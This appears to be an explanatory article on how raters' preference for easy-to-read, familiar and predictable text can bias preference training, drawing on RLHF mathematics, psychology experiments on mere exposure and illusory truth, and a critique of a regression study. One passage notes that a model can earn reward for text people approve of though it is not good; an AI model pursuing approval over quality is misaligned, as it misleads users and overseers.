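# How Raters' Preference for Fluent and Familiar Text Shapes Preference Training

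## How human judgments become a training target

Preference training is a stage in building chat assistants in which people compare a language model's answers and developers adjust the model to give more answers like the ones people chose. Before this stage, developers train the model on a vast body of writing to predict what comes next. The resulting base model often continues a question with more questions instead of answering it. Preference training spread because nobody can write a formula for a good answer, but most people can say which of two answers they think is better.

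Psychologists have found that people tend to like and believe text that is easy to read or feels familiar. If raters, the people who compare a model's answers, share this tendency, their choices will reward ease and familiarity along with quality. How much this affects the finished model depends on the steps that turn those choices into a trained model.

### One prompt, from two answers to a trained model

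The standard method comes from *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), OpenAI's paper on InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. About 40 contractors supplied the human judgments. One of the paper's sample prompts is a request for a short story in which a bear goes to the beach, befriends a seal and returns home. It is a useful example because no single story is correct.

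The base model first has to learn to answer prompts. Contractors wrote example answers to about 13,000 prompts, and the researchers trained the base model to imitate them, a step called supervised fine-tuning (SFT). The SFT model generates its words partly at random, so the same prompt yields a different story each time. Suppose it produces story A, which opens "Once upon a time" and goes through the bear's day in order, and story B, which opens in the middle of a quarrel between the seal and a gull. A rater reads both and marks A as better. The prompt, the two stories and the mark make up one preference pair. Rather than comparing just two answers, InstructGPT's contractors ranked four to nine at a time, which speeds up collection because a ranking of nine contains 36 pairs.

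Next, the developers train a reward model to give chosen answers higher scores than rejected ones. The reward model is usually a copy of the SFT model with a new final layer that outputs a single number. Finally, the SFT model generates answers to another set of prompts, the reward model scores each answer, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm updates the language model to make high-scoring answers more likely. The whole sequence is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

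No rater reads the stories in that last step; the reward model scores them in the raters' place. Casper, Davies and colleagues (2023) explain in *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that developers fit the reward model to human approval because they have no direct measure of what is good. A language model can therefore gain reward for text that people would approve of even when it isn't good.

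### From choices to scores

Turning choices into scores takes a rule, and the usual one is the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each answer a score r and ties the scores to the chance that a rater prefers A to B:

P(A over B) = exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B)))

Put the other way round, the difference between the scores equals the logarithm of the odds:

r(A) − r(B) = ln(P / (1 − P))

If 60 of 100 raters choose story A, the score difference is ln(0.6/0.4) = 0.405. An even split gives 0, and a 90% preference gives 2.197. Only the difference matters, because adding the same constant to both scores doesn't change the probability. In training, the developers minimize −ln P(chosen over rejected), averaged over all the pairs. With the 60–40 split, the average for that pair is lowest when the score difference is 0.405.

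InstructGPT's contractors also rated overall quality from 1 to 7 and flagged faults such as invented facts, but the formula for training the reward model uses only their rankings. The 0.405 would therefore be the same whether sixty raters thought A had the better plot or thought the plots equally good and found A easier to read.

With the score as its only target, reinforcement learning can drift toward odd texts that the reward model happens to overrate. Developers therefore add a penalty for moving away from a reference model, normally the SFT model. For a given prompt, training maximizes

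average of r(y) − β · KL(π ‖ π₀)

Here y is an answer from the model being trained, π(y) is the probability that this model gives the answer, and π₀(y) is the probability under the reference model. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the average of ln(π(y)/π₀(y)) over answers from the model being trained. It is zero when the two models match and positive otherwise. The KL coefficient β sets the weight of the penalty, so a smaller β means stronger optimization.

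This problem has an exact solution, which Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on the subject, derives line by line:

π*(y) = π₀(y) · exp(r(y)/β) / Z

Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to one. The quantity to maximize simplifies to β ln Z − β · KL(π ‖ π*). Training cannot change the first term, and the second reaches its maximum, zero, only when π equals π*.

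Suppose the reference model is equally likely to write story A or story B. At the optimum, the odds of A against B are exp(0.405/β). With β = 1, they are 1.5 to 1, the same 60–40 split as among the raters. With β = 0.1, they are 1.5 to the tenth power, or about 58 to 1, so A makes up 98% of the cases in which either story appears. Real training only approximates this optimum, but strong optimization can still make a model almost always choose what only a modest majority of raters preferred.

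In *Direct Preference Optimization* (DPO), Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) rearranged the equation to express an answer's reward as β · ln(π(y)/π₀(y)) plus a term that cancels when two answers to the same prompt are compared. DPO substitutes this expression into the Bradley–Terry formula and trains the language model directly on the preference pairs, without a separate reward model or reinforcement learning. RLHF and DPO can start from the same labels, and any bias in those labels affects both.

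### Fluency, familiarity and typicality

Story A may have won its votes because it was easy to read, felt familiar, or was predictable. It is hard to evaluate the evidence about raters without distinguishing these properties.

Fluency is how easily a person processes a text, whatever makes it easy. Plain syntax, a clean typeface and rhyme all increase it. Engineers often use the word to mean grammatical correctness, but a grammatical sentence can still be hard to process. Familiarity is a reader's sense of having met a text, or something much like it, before. Typicality is how predictable a text is to a base model, and doesn't depend on a reader. Researchers usually measure it by log-likelihood, the logarithm of the probability that the model gives the text, averaged over its tokens (words or pieces of words).

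"Once upon a time" is fluent, familiar and predictable to a language model, but other texts have only some of these properties. A clear explanation of a theorem the reader has never seen is fluent but unfamiliar. A nursery rhyme in messy handwriting is familiar but slow to read. A software licence is highly predictable to a model trained on thousands of them, but most people find it tiring to read.

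Typicality bias is a preference for the more typical of two equally good answers, defined in terms of raters' choices and a model's probabilities. Finding this bias does not show that the favoured answers felt easy or familiar to the raters. That conclusion is an inference from psychology and needs separate evidence.

### Why more raters do not remove a shared bias

Raters often disagree. The contractors who labelled InstructGPT's training data agreed with one another 72.6% of the time. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), an early trial of the method, the researchers agreed with one another only about 60% of the time when choosing among four samples. Some of these differences average out over many labels.

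We can write a rater's impression of how much better A is than B as d + b + e, where d is the real difference in quality, b is the raters' shared lean toward easier text, and e is the individual rater's error. Averaging over n raters with independent errors divides the typical error by the square root of n, so a hundred raters cut it to a tenth, but b stays the same. If two stories are equally good and b is worth 0.405 on the Bradley–Terry scale, the easier one will draw about 60% of the votes whether there are a hundred raters or a million, and adding raters only makes the estimate of that share more precise.

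Taking a majority vote before training increases the bias toward the easier story. In this example, a single rater picks the easier story 60% of the time, a majority of three picks it 64.8% of the time, and a majority of 101 picks it about 98% of the time.

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, apply the same reasoning to another possible cause, the strain raters work under. No measurements support their hypothesis yet, but the statistical point does not depend on the cause. They also distinguish a persistent shift in one direction, which averaging does not remove even if every rater judges independently, from correlation between raters, which reduces the number of independent opinions in the data. According to *Odds Law* (2026), n voters whose errors have correlation γ are equivalent to n / (1 + (n − 1)γ) independent voters, so at a correlation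 of 0.1, a thousand voters are equivalent to about ten.

A majority vote amplifies whatever most raters do, including their mistakes. In *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*, Epping, Caplin and colleagues (2026) reanalysed experiments in which students sorted pictures of white blood cells into cancerous and non-cancerous. People say "no" more often when what they are looking for is rare. When a quarter of the cells were cancerous, majority votes missed fewer of them than single students did, though the votes were still biased toward "no". When only a tenth were cancerous, the average student missed 51.1% of them, and the miss rate rose as the crowd grew from one student to seven. The task did not involve text, so the result supports the mechanism but leaves open whether raters of text share a bias.

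Systems that learn how to combine judgments also have this problem. In a simulation, *Approximating Human Preferences Using a Multi-Judge Learned System* (2025) found that a system trained to predict human ratings performed fairly well when the researchers added random noise to the ratings, but did worse when they shifted the ratings consistently up or down.

Agreement among raters is not a safeguard either, because two people who both favour the smoother text will agree with each other and pass a quality check based on agreement. The 2019 study's researchers had a related worry about testing, and called it "perilous" to evaluate a model with the same people who had supplied its training labels. A good result shows that the model has fitted those people's judgments, but not that the judgments captured what the developers cared about.

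### Clarity as a merit, ease as a bias

Raters sometimes have good reason to prefer the answer that is easier to read. Someone who asks how a vaccine works wants an explanation they can follow, so clarity is part of what makes the answer good. Lambert considers an answer's style of presentation crucial to how people learn from it. When a rater prefers an explanation because it is clearer, a reward model should learn that preference.

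Ease of reading becomes a bias when it sways a judgment about something else. A rater who changes their mind about which of two claims is true because one is in a cleaner typeface is biased, since a typeface isn't evidence for a claim. Similarly, a user who asks for an unusual story has reason to mark story A down for being predictable, and a rater who calls it the more creative story because it reads smoothly has made a mistake.

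People who understand a subject often explain it more clearly, so readers have reason to trust clear prose a little more. But clarity is much weaker evidence of accuracy when the writer is a language model, which can write just as smoothly when it is wrong.

An ordinary preference label records only one overall verdict, so it cannot show which of these happened. Researchers can find out by keeping the content the same while varying how easy the text is to read, or by asking raters to judge clarity and truth separately.

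### Where the judgments come from today

Language models, called model judges, now do much of the labelling in place of human raters. Lambert puts the price of a human preference label in 2026 at a dollar or more, sometimes above ten dollars, and that of a model judge's label at under a cent. Academic experiments have found the two kinds of label about equally useful, and Lambert advises newcomers to start with model judges' labels. The leading laboratories still treat their human preference data as a competitive advantage, and NVIDIA has described training on a mixture of the two.

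The proportions in the newest models are unknown outside the companies that make them. Lambert also reports that, as of 2026, no open model has come with both fully open human preference data and an account of how its makers collected it. Outside researchers therefore have to look for rater bias in public datasets, which may differ from those the largest developers use.

Developers now also use training signals other than preference labels. For mathematics and similar tasks, they can reward a model when an automatic check confirms its answer, without relying on a rater's taste. Lambert describes preference training as largely governing style and the subtle qualities that are hard to quantify. Raters' liking for easy text can also affect these qualities the most.

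Lambert's rule of thumb is that human preference data are "high-noise and low-bias" and model-made data are low-noise and high-bias. The claim about human data is doubtful where fluency is concerned. Lambert himself lists rater biases, including a preference for long answers and for answers that agree with the user, and a shared preference for easy text would be another. The claim about model-made data has firmer support. *JABER* (2026), a proposal for quality control in data labelling, cites evidence that model judges are influenced by an answer's length and position, and that their errors are substantially correlated. Judges from the same model family, or with the same training data, are especially likely to make the same errors, so a panel of them may provide far fewer independent opinions than it has members.

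## Laboratory evidence that ease and repetition raise liking and belief

The idea that raters favour easy and familiar text comes from two findings in experimental psychology. In the mere-exposure effect, people like something more after repeated contact with it. In the truth effect, people judge a statement to be truer when they have encountered it before or when it is made easier to process. Psychologists have tested both effects for decades, mostly with nonsense words, photographs and trivia. Their results give a rough estimate of how large raters' bias might be, and some conditions under which it should grow or vanish.

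### Repetition and liking

The standard test of liking comes from *Attitudinal Effects of Mere Exposure* (Zajonc, 1968). Zajonc told 72 people they would be learning to pronounce foreign words. On each trial, a participant looked at a nonsense word on a card for about two seconds, heard the experimenter pronounce it and repeated it aloud. Over 86 trials, two words appeared 25 times each, two appeared ten times each, and others appeared five times, twice or once. Zajonc rotated the words so that those common for some participants were rare for others.

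He then told the participants that the words were Turkish adjectives and asked them to guess, on a scale from 0 to 6, whether each meant something bad or good. The list now included two words they had never seen. Participants guessed better meanings for the words they had seen more often. This held for all twelve words, which would happen by chance about once in 4,000 experiments.

Words get easier to say with practice, so the participants might have been responding to that ease. Zajonc therefore repeated the experiment with Chinese-like characters, which the participants only looked at, and found the effect for eleven of the twelve. Both experiments measured guesses about meaning. In a third, he showed people yearbook photographs of men and asked how much they might like each man. Participants rated nine of the twelve faces higher when they had seen them more often.

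Zajonc thought repetition works by wearing down initial wariness. Without any exposure, average ratings were between 2.56 and 2.79, just below the neutral point of 3, so repetition may have made mildly unwelcome things acceptable. He also measured skin conductance, a sign of arousal, while people looked at nonsense words. The response to a word shrank over its first seven or eight appearances and then levelled off, while a new word still produced a strong response late in the session.

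For the words and characters, ratings rose in a straight line with the logarithm of the number of exposures, so going from one exposure to two adds as much as going from ten to twenty. This could explain why another research team found no effect when it repeated ordinary English words up to ten times. If someone has already seen a word 1,000 times, ten more exposures would raise their rating less than a two-hundredth as much as going from one exposure to ten. By the same rule, seeing a stock phrase a few more times during a shift should hardly change how much a rater likes it. But a phrase the rater has seen thousands of times could still have an advantage over one they have seen twice.

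### Whether liking keeps rising

Robert Bornstein's 1989 meta-analysis pooled 208 experiments from the two decades after Zajonc's monograph and found an average correlation of 0.26 between exposure and liking, or a gap of roughly half a standard deviation between repeated and unrepeated items. The effect varied with factors including the complexity of the material, the length of each exposure and the number of repetitions.

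On a logarithmic curve, liking would keep rising ever more slowly, but Zajonc stopped at 25 exposures and left open whether it eventually falls. Montoya, Horton and colleagues (2017), in *A re-examination of the mere exposure effect*, analysed 268 curves from 81 articles and found that liking rose, levelled off and then declined, forming an inverted U, for visual material but not for sounds. *Headlines win elections*, an experiment on invented news media, cites earlier evidence that about ten presentations reliably raise liking and that the effect reverses for some kinds of material, especially at 30 or more.

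The effect of repetition also depends on when people give their ratings. In a typical mere-exposure study, people first see the items without judging them and rate them afterwards. In other experiments, people rate an item every time it appears, and their ratings often fall with repetition. *Aesthetic Processing Differences Between Representational and Defamiliarized Photographic Images* suggests that this difference in task may explain the conflicting results. Raters' work is closer to the second design. A rater who has judged fifty answers with the same cheerful opening may have grown tired of it, even if they would have liked it the first time.

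Curiosity, like boredom, is a reason to doubt that people always prefer the familiar. People and animals that are free to explore tend to turn toward new things. Zajonc replied that looking at something is not the same as liking it, and cited experiments in which the more one group explored an item, the less another group tended to like it, with correlations between −0.60 and −0.69. His reply works for faces and nonsense words, which people may inspect because they are unsure of them. It is weaker for a request such as "write me an unusual story", where the user wants novelty for its own sake.

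### Repetition and belief

Hasher, Goldstein and Toppino (1977), in *Frequency and the conference of referential validity*, extended the study of repetition to belief. Students read 60 plausible claims about subjects such as politics, sports and the arts, and rated their confidence that each one was true or false. Few of them were likely to know the answers. The students came back twice, at two-week intervals, and some statements appeared in all three sessions. Ratings of the repeated statements rose, whether they were true or false, and ratings of the others did not change.

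The fullest estimate of this effect comes from *Systematic review and meta-analysis of the evidence for an illusory truth effect* (Ye, Attali and colleagues, 2026), which pooled 182 studies with 31,184 participants. The effect is measured as Hedges' g, the difference between the average ratings of repeated and new statements in standard deviations. Small studies had reported larger effects than big ones, which suggests that some small studies with weak results were never published. After correcting for these missing studies, Ye and colleagues estimated g at 0.37. In an earlier meta-analysis of 51 studies, Dechêne and colleagues (2010) estimated the effect at about 0.5 for comparisons between repeated and new statements, and at 0.39 for comparisons between a statement's later rating and its own earlier one.

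If the two sets of ratings follow normal curves with the same spread, a g of 0.37 means that a randomly chosen repeated statement gets a higher rating than a randomly chosen new one about 60% of the time. The average conceals large differences between studies, as the breakdown by Ye and colleagues shows:

| Studies | Effect size (g) | 95% confidence interval | Number of estimates |
|---|---|---|---|
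| All | 0.37 | 0.30 to 0.44 | 366 |
| Trivia and other standard statements | 0.41 | 0.33 to 0.48 | 309 |
| News headlines | 0.17 | 0.01 to 0.34 | 43 |
| People first read the statements passively | 0.47 | 0.34 to 0.60 | 73 |
| People first did an unrelated task with them | 0.42 | 0.34 to 0.50 | 213 |
| People first judged whether they were true | 0.10 | −0.03 to 0.23 | 78 |
| Repetition word for word | 0.36 | 0.29 to 0.44 | 350 |
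| Repetition in different words | 0.63 | 0.35 to 0.91 | 16 |
| Test more than a week later | 0.25 | 0.06 to 0.44 | 41 |

Repeating a statement makes people believe it more, but this effect nearly disappears if they judge whether the statement is true when they first read it. Rewording the statement does not seem to weaken the effect. The measured effect is larger for reworded statements, but that figure comes from few estimates and the difference may be due to chance. A rater could therefore find a claim more credible because they have read it elsewhere in different words.

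Most of these experiments used statements obscure enough that people had to guess. In *Knowledge Does Not Protect Against Illusory Truth* (2015), Fazio and colleagues tested whether repetition also affects people who know the right answer. One of their false statements was that the short pleated skirt Scots wear is called a "sari". In the first experiment, the researchers used published norms to decide which facts people would know. In the second, they checked each participant's own knowledge afterwards. Repetition raised belief in false statements even among people who knew the right answer.

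Fazio and colleagues concluded that people can judge a statement by how easy it is to process, without consulting what they know. *Rethinking Knowledge's Impact on the Illusory Truth Effect* (2025) disputes that ease comes before knowledge. Its reanalysis of existing data could not separate an ease-first model from a knowledge-first one, but two new experiments with 324 participants, designed to tell the models apart, favoured the knowledge-first model. If that result holds up, ease should sway raters mainly on points they know little about. Under either model, knowledge only partly protects people from the effect, although Ye and colleagues note that repetition has not reliably raised belief in extremely implausible statements.

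### Ease without repetition

Repeating a statement makes it easier to process, but people may also remember having seen it. To isolate the effect of ease, researchers vary features unrelated to the content. *Metacognitive experiences as information* (Schwarz, Jalbert and colleagues, 2021) lists the contrast between text and background, the legibility of handwriting, the typeface, the clarity of a recording and the familiarity of a speaker's accent.

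Reber and Schwarz (1999), in *Effects of Perceptual Fluency on Judgments of Truth*, showed 229 students 32 statements such as "Osorno is in Chile" on a white background, some in colours that were easy to read (blue or red) and others in colours that were harder to read (green, yellow or light blue). The students judged the hard-to-read statements true about as often as chance would predict, and the easy-to-read ones somewhat more often. Reber and Schwarz concluded that ease of reading can raise belief without repetition. The effect was small, at about 0.13 standard deviations. By the same conversion as before, an easy-to-read statement would win against a hard-to-read one about 54% of the time.

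Even that may be too high. Aktepe and Heck (2025), in *Revisiting the effect of discrepant perceptual fluency on truth judgments*, ran two online studies and found no effect of colour contrast on judged truth. Participants read the high-contrast statements faster, so the contrast had made reading easier, as intended. When Aktepe and Heck combined their data with the published studies, the effect looked less robust than researchers had thought.

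These results do not show that ease of reading generally matters less than repetition. One reviewer of the meta-analysis by Ye and colleagues noted in the published *Peer Review File* (2026) that such a comparison would need both methods to produce the same felt ease, and nobody had matched them. Changing the ink colour may have only a small effect on how easy text feels to read. Two chatbot answers on a rater's screen usually share a typeface and colour but differ in wording, organization and how well they fit what the reader expects, and experiments with coloured text provide little evidence about the effects of those differences.

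### Why ease might please and persuade

According to the hedonic account, easy processing itself feels good. It takes less effort, and it may be a sign that the mind has recognized something or that the thing is familiar and so probably safe. People then attribute the pleasant feeling to whatever they are looking at.

This fits the evidence on liking better than the evidence on belief, since a pleasant sentence need not seem true. The main proposal for belief is that people have learned to treat ease as a sign of truth. There is one true statement about where Paris is and many false ones, so people hear the true one more often and process it more easily. The same reviewer noted that ease does go along with coherence, agreement among other people and fit with what one already knows. People make mistakes when they don't notice that the ease came from something else, such as a clear typeface.

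If people learn this link, they should be able to unlearn it. Scholl, Greifeneder and Bless (2014), in *When Fluency Signals Truth*, describe an earlier experiment by Christian Unkelbach in which the easy-to-read statements in a training phase were the false ones. Afterwards, participants judged easy statements less true than hard ones. This reversal is hard to explain with the hedonic account, because the easy statements should have felt just as pleasant as before.

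Ye and colleagues also discuss the referential theory, which holds that a statement seems true when its parts call up memories that are consistent with each other. Repetition strengthens the connections between those memories, which makes the statement easier to process. On this theory, an answer that joins familiar ideas in the usual way could seem true even in clumsy prose, and polishing the sentences would do little to make it seem truer.

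A third line of research has found that people often prefer the most typical member of a category, or prototype, even when they have never seen it. *The Architecture of Prototype Preferences* (Vogel, Ingendahl and Winkielman, 2020) describes a 2006 experiment by Piotr Winkielman and colleagues with random dot patterns. The researchers placed eight dots on a grid to make a prototype, then moved some of the dots to make variants. Participants studied variants of two prototypes without seeing either prototype. When tested, they classified the more typical patterns faster, and they liked patterns more when they could classify them faster. Prototypes therefore seem to appeal to people partly because they are easy to classify.

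This is the closest laboratory parallel to a typical answer from a language model. A rater has never seen that exact answer, so mere exposure to it cannot explain a preference for it, but it may be a typical example of a kind of text the rater knows well.

Vogel and colleagues found that the preference for a prototype over new variants reverses when the patterns are associated with something unpleasant. They paired one family of dot patterns with pleasant photographs, such as a puppy, and another with unpleasant ones, such as dental treatment. Participants rated the patterns from 1 to 9. The prototype averaged 6.30 and new variants 6.00 in the pleasant family, compared with 4.01 and 4.20 in the unpleasant family. A second experiment, which never mentioned categories, produced the same result with slightly larger differences. In a third, the prototype's lower rating in the unpleasant family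 was not statistically significant.

The differences are small, and dots differ greatly from prose, but the reversal matters for raters because people's feelings about a category seem to attach more strongly to its prototype than to less typical members. Raters who enjoy bedtime stories may prefer the most typical one, while those who have come to dislike the standard chatbot style may prefer the answer furthest from it.

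### Ease by contrast

People may notice changes in how easy something is to read more than the level of ease itself. Someone who has read ten faint statements in a row might notice a clear one, but take clear print for granted if every statement had it. This idea, called relative fluency, seems to apply well to preference pairs, because a rater always has a second answer to compare with the first.

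In a 2008 experiment by Hansen, Dechêne and Wänke, colour contrast affected judged truth when a statement was easier or harder to read than the preceding statements had led people to expect. Aktepe and Heck tried to replicate this finding. They varied how many hard or easy statements came before a switch to the other kind, but neither the switch nor the level of contrast changed people's judgments.

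The evidence for repetition is less clear. The reviewer of Ye and colleagues' paper wrote that the truth effect is larger when people judge a mixture of old and new statements than when they judge only old ones, and cited experiments that compared the two. The pooled effect was also larger when each participant saw both kinds of statement (0.38) than when separate groups saw old and new statements (0.17). But only five of the 366 estimates came from separate groups, and the confidence interval for their pooled effect ran from −0.28 to 0.61, so the comparison is inconclusive.

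However, a bias in preference pairs does not depend on relative fluency. If a given level of ease adds the same appeal whatever the rater has read before, the easier answer in a pair still gains more and wins more often. Relative fluency would increase this advantage, and the failed replication casts doubt only on that increase.

### When people set ease aside

People often stop relying on ease when they notice where it comes from. Scholl and colleagues review experiments in which participants judged how assertive they were by how easily examples came to mind. Participants stopped doing this once they had an unrelated explanation for the ease. In other experiments, people overcorrected and let an obvious source of ease count against what they were judging.

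A side-by-side comparison could therefore strengthen or weaken the influence of ease, because it makes a difference in ease more noticeable but can also make the cause easier to spot. A rater who sees that one answer has tidy headings and the other is a solid block of text may decide to ignore the layout. Familiar phrasing and predictable arguments are harder to discount because they do not stand out as separate from the content.

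People also learn from experience how far to trust ease. In the first of five experiments, Scholl and colleagues asked 88 students to judge obscure statements shown in high or low colour contrast and told them after each one whether they had been right. They arranged the feedback so that going by readability helped one group judge correctly but was no help to the other. Across the experiments, people relied on readability more when it had led them to correct answers than when it had misled them.

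Raters of open-ended answers seldom find out whether a claim they accepted was false. If their only feedback is how often they agree with other raters, and those raters also favour easy text, they may even learn to treat ease as a sign of truth. These experiments did not test that arrangement, but the prediction follows from how the students learned.

### From short statements to long answers

A rater comparing two answers to a medical question differs in almost every way from a student judging where Osorno is. The rater reads several hundred words, has a second answer to compare, works for pay and may be able to look things up. People in the experiments had little to judge by except how easy or familiar a statement felt. Scholl and colleagues, for instance, chose statements that between 40% and 60% of people in a pretest had thought true. When one answer is plainly better, a slight pull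 toward the one that is easier to read should rarely change the label. The laboratory results apply best to closely matched answers, and to claims that a rater can neither recognize nor check.

Paying raters for accuracy may not prevent the truth effect, since Ye and colleagues cite evidence that it persists despite such rewards. They also found that the effect nearly disappears when people judge a claim's truth on first reading. That should help when a rater evaluates a claim in one answer and sees it again in the next. It helps less with a claim the rater first read in the news months earlier, because nobody had asked them to judge it then.

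Developers probably could not identify and exclude a few susceptible raters, because the size of a person's truth effect in one session poorly predicts its size in another. Almost all of the articles that Ye and colleagues pooled came from Europe and North America, and raters elsewhere may differ.

None of these experiments addresses how the length of a text changes the effect of ease. A long answer has easy and hard passages, but readers judge it as a whole. The advantage of ease might add up over many sentences, or it might disappear once readers have enough content to judge by.

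Small effects matter because strong optimization can magnify them, as it did the 60–40 split between the two bear stories. Suppose that a 54% preference, the size of the original colour-contrast effect, carried over to pairs of equally good answers. The score difference would be about 0.15, and by the same calculation a model trained with β = 0.1 would produce the easier answer of the two about 81% of the time, a ratio of about 4.3 to 1. The carry-over is only an assumption, and Aktepe and Heck's results suggest that the colour effect itself may be close to zero.

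The nearest precedent for typicality is Zajonc's work on word frequency. He asked 100 students to choose the more favourable word in each of 154 pairs of opposites, and in 126 of them the favoured word was also the more common one in print. He cautioned that the cause could run either way. People may like roses because they see so many, or growers may plant many because people like them. Letters are a clearer case, because people tend to prefer the look of the more common ones, and that preference doesn't explain why English uses those letters more often.

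Predictable answers may resemble text that writers produce often because readers find it useful, so a rater who chooses one may be choosing well. To find out whether raters also reward predictability itself, researchers need pairs of answers that are equally good but differ in predictability.

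## Testing whether raters reward predictable answers

In *Verbalized Sampling*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) used HelpSteer, a public NVIDIA dataset in which raters scored each answer from 0 to 4 on several qualities, including correctness and overall helpfulness. They paired answers to the same prompt that had the same correctness score and found that, on average, raters scored the more predictable answer as more helpful.

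Later work already relies on this finding. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) cites *Verbalized Sampling*, which appeared at ICML 2026, a leading machine-learning conference, as identifying a root cause of mode collapse, the narrowing of a model's answers to a few common ones. The argument in *Verbalized Sampling* starts from the claim that people reward predictability itself, which depends on how well the matching separated predictability from quality.

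### A regression on equally correct answers

Zhang and colleagues start from a formula for the score that raters' choices imply:

r(x, y) = r_true(x, y) + α · ln π₀(y | x) + ε(x)

Here x is the prompt, y is an answer, and r_true is how useful the answer actually is. The next term is the answer's log-likelihood under a base model, multiplied by a weight, α. Predictability has no effect on the score if α is zero, but if α is positive, the more predictable of two equally useful answers gets the higher score. The noise term ε depends only on the prompt, so it cancels when two answers to the same prompt are compared.

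If A and B are equally useful, r_true cancels as well, and the Bradley–Terry model gives

ln(odds of A over B) = α · (ℓ(A) − ℓ(B))

where ℓ is log-likelihood. Researchers can therefore estimate α by logistic regression, with the answer that raters found more helpful as the outcome and the difference in log-likelihood as the predictor. Zhang and colleagues used equal correctness scores as a stand-in for equal usefulness, which left them with 6,874 pairs. They calculated log-likelihoods, averaged over each answer's tokens, under two large base models, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B and Z.ai's GLM 4.5. They then repeated the analysis on all 28,283 pairs, with the difference in correctness as a second predictor.

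| Base model | Pairs | α | Standard error | Odds ratio per standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | 6,874, equal correctness | 0.57 | 0.07 | 1.42 |
| GLM 4.5 | 6,874, equal correctness | 0.65 | 0.07 | 1.47 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | All 28,283, adjusted for correctness | 0.46 | 0.05 | 1.80 |
| GLM 4.5 | All 28,283, adjusted for correctness | 0.49 | 0.05 | 1.83 |

An α of 0.57 means that if A's tokens are on average one natural-log unit more predictable than B's, or about 2.7 times as probable, the odds that raters find A more helpful are 1.77 to 1 (exp(0.57)). Most matched pairs differ by less than that. The odds ratios imply that the difference in predictability has a standard deviation of about 0.6 units. An answer one standard deviation more predictable than its rival wins about 59% of the time by the Llama estimate and 60% by the GLM estimate. The paper describes the effect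 as a rise of 17 to 19 percentage points in the chance of winning, which is the change across two standard deviations. By the Llama estimate, the chance rises from 41% for an answer one standard deviation less predictable than its rival to 59% for an answer one standard deviation more predictable.

Both estimates are many times their standard errors, so chance is a very unlikely explanation.

Across all pairs, α is smaller but the odds ratios are larger. This is possible because the odds ratio also depends on how widely the pairs differ in predictability. The implied standard deviation of these differences is about 1.2 to 1.3 units across all pairs, twice that of the matched pairs. Answers with different correctness scores therefore tend to differ much more in predictability. Perhaps many of the answers that raters marked as incorrect were also odd in other ways, such as straying from the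 question. If so, log-likelihood partly tracks quality.

The formula also uses the log-likelihood of the whole answer, while the regression uses the average per token. For two answers of 200 tokens each, a difference of 1 in the average is a difference of 200 in the total, so a weight of 0.57 on the average corresponds to a weight of about 0.003 on the total. Anyone who uses the estimate to predict how preference training changes a model has to account for this.

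### Four more datasets

Zhang and colleagues also sampled 2,500 preference pairs from each of four other datasets and counted how often a base model assigned a higher probability to the preferred answer than to the rejected one. Across five base models with 4 billion to 70 billion parameters, the rate was 4 to 12 percentage points above the 50% expected by chance. The margin of error for a sample of this size is about two points, so even the lowest rates are above chance.

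This is weaker evidence than the regression, because most of these datasets have no separate correctness scores and the researchers did not match the answers on quality. If base models tend to assign higher probability to better answers, raters who care only about quality will also choose the more probable answer more than half the time.

GPT-4 supplied the labels in UltraFeedback, so they are evidence about a model judge rather than human raters, and the Skywork dataset mixes labels from different sources. The evidence about human raters therefore comes from OpenAI's TL;DR dataset of summaries and HelpSteer2, the successor to HelpSteer. HelpSteer2 has the same separate ratings as HelpSteer, so researchers could repeat the matched regression on it.

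The rates were higher with larger base models. *Why is AI-generated language so hard to understand?* (Clark, Martin and Mahowald, 2026) notes, in a review of earlier research, that larger models often predict human reading times less well than smaller ones do. If raters were choosing the answer that was easier to read, we might therefore expect the smaller models' likelihoods to match their choices better. The higher rates with larger models fit better with the idea that larger models assign higher probability to good answers. This is only indirect evidence, since nobody measured how long raters took to read these answers.

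### Other reasons the predictable answer might win

Answers matched on correctness can still differ in quality in many other ways. Suppose that in 100 matched pairs, the two answers are equally good in 70, the more predictable one is better in 24, and the less predictable one is better in 6. Raters with no typicality bias would split the 70 evenly and choose the better answer in the other 30. The more predictable answer would win 35 + 24 = 59 times, which is about what Zhang and colleagues found for a difference of one standard deviation.

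A preference for coherent answers could produce this pattern. Nik Khah and Bahreini (2026), in *Is the Judge Its Twin?*, cite evidence that text sampled to be improbable is often defective, and that quality falls at both ends of the likelihood range. A garbled answer is improbable, and raters are right to mark it down. A repetitive answer can be highly predictable and still poor. The regression fits a single slope across the whole range, so it cannot show where in that range the advantage arises. If α comes mostly from raters avoiding garbled answers, it is weak evidence of how they choose between two well-written stories, which is where a typicality bias would matter most.

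The measure partly reflects relevance, because the base model calculates an answer's probability given the prompt. An answer that ignores the question will usually be less predictable than one that addresses it, even if it reads smoothly. A correctness score may not fully capture relevance, because an accurate answer can still fail to address the question.

Length can also affect the average. *On the Step Length Confounding in LLM Reasoning Data Selection* (2026) found that the average log-likelihood of model-written reasoning rises with response length. One reason is that a text's opening words are hard to predict, and a short text has few other words to offset them. In an extreme case, Nik Khah and Bahreini had a model's story that consisted only of the word "Silence", which looked very improbable until they put the writing prompt in front of it. Zhang and colleagues' formula includes the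 prompt, which should remove the worst of the problem. But if longer answers still look more predictable and raters favour longer answers, length could account for part of α.

How much length explains raters' choices depends on the dataset. *Preference learning in shades of gray* (Oprea and Bâra, 2026) found that in a large set of human preferences published by Anthropic, chosen answers averaged 956 characters and rejected ones 940, a difference of about three words. Length would explain little with a gap that small, but HelpSteer's raters may have behaved differently.

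Another problem is that the correctness scores also came from raters. If text that is easy to read seems truer, as the experiments on the truth effect suggest, a rater may give a fluent answer a 3 when it deserves a 2. Matching would then pair it with a less fluent answer that deserves its 3. The correctness scores would already include some of the influence of fluency, and α would understate the rest. But a five-point scale is coarse and raters make mistakes, so two answers that both scored 3 may differ in accuracy. If the more accurate one also tends to be more predictable, α includes a reward for accuracy and overstates the bias. The published results don't show which error is larger.

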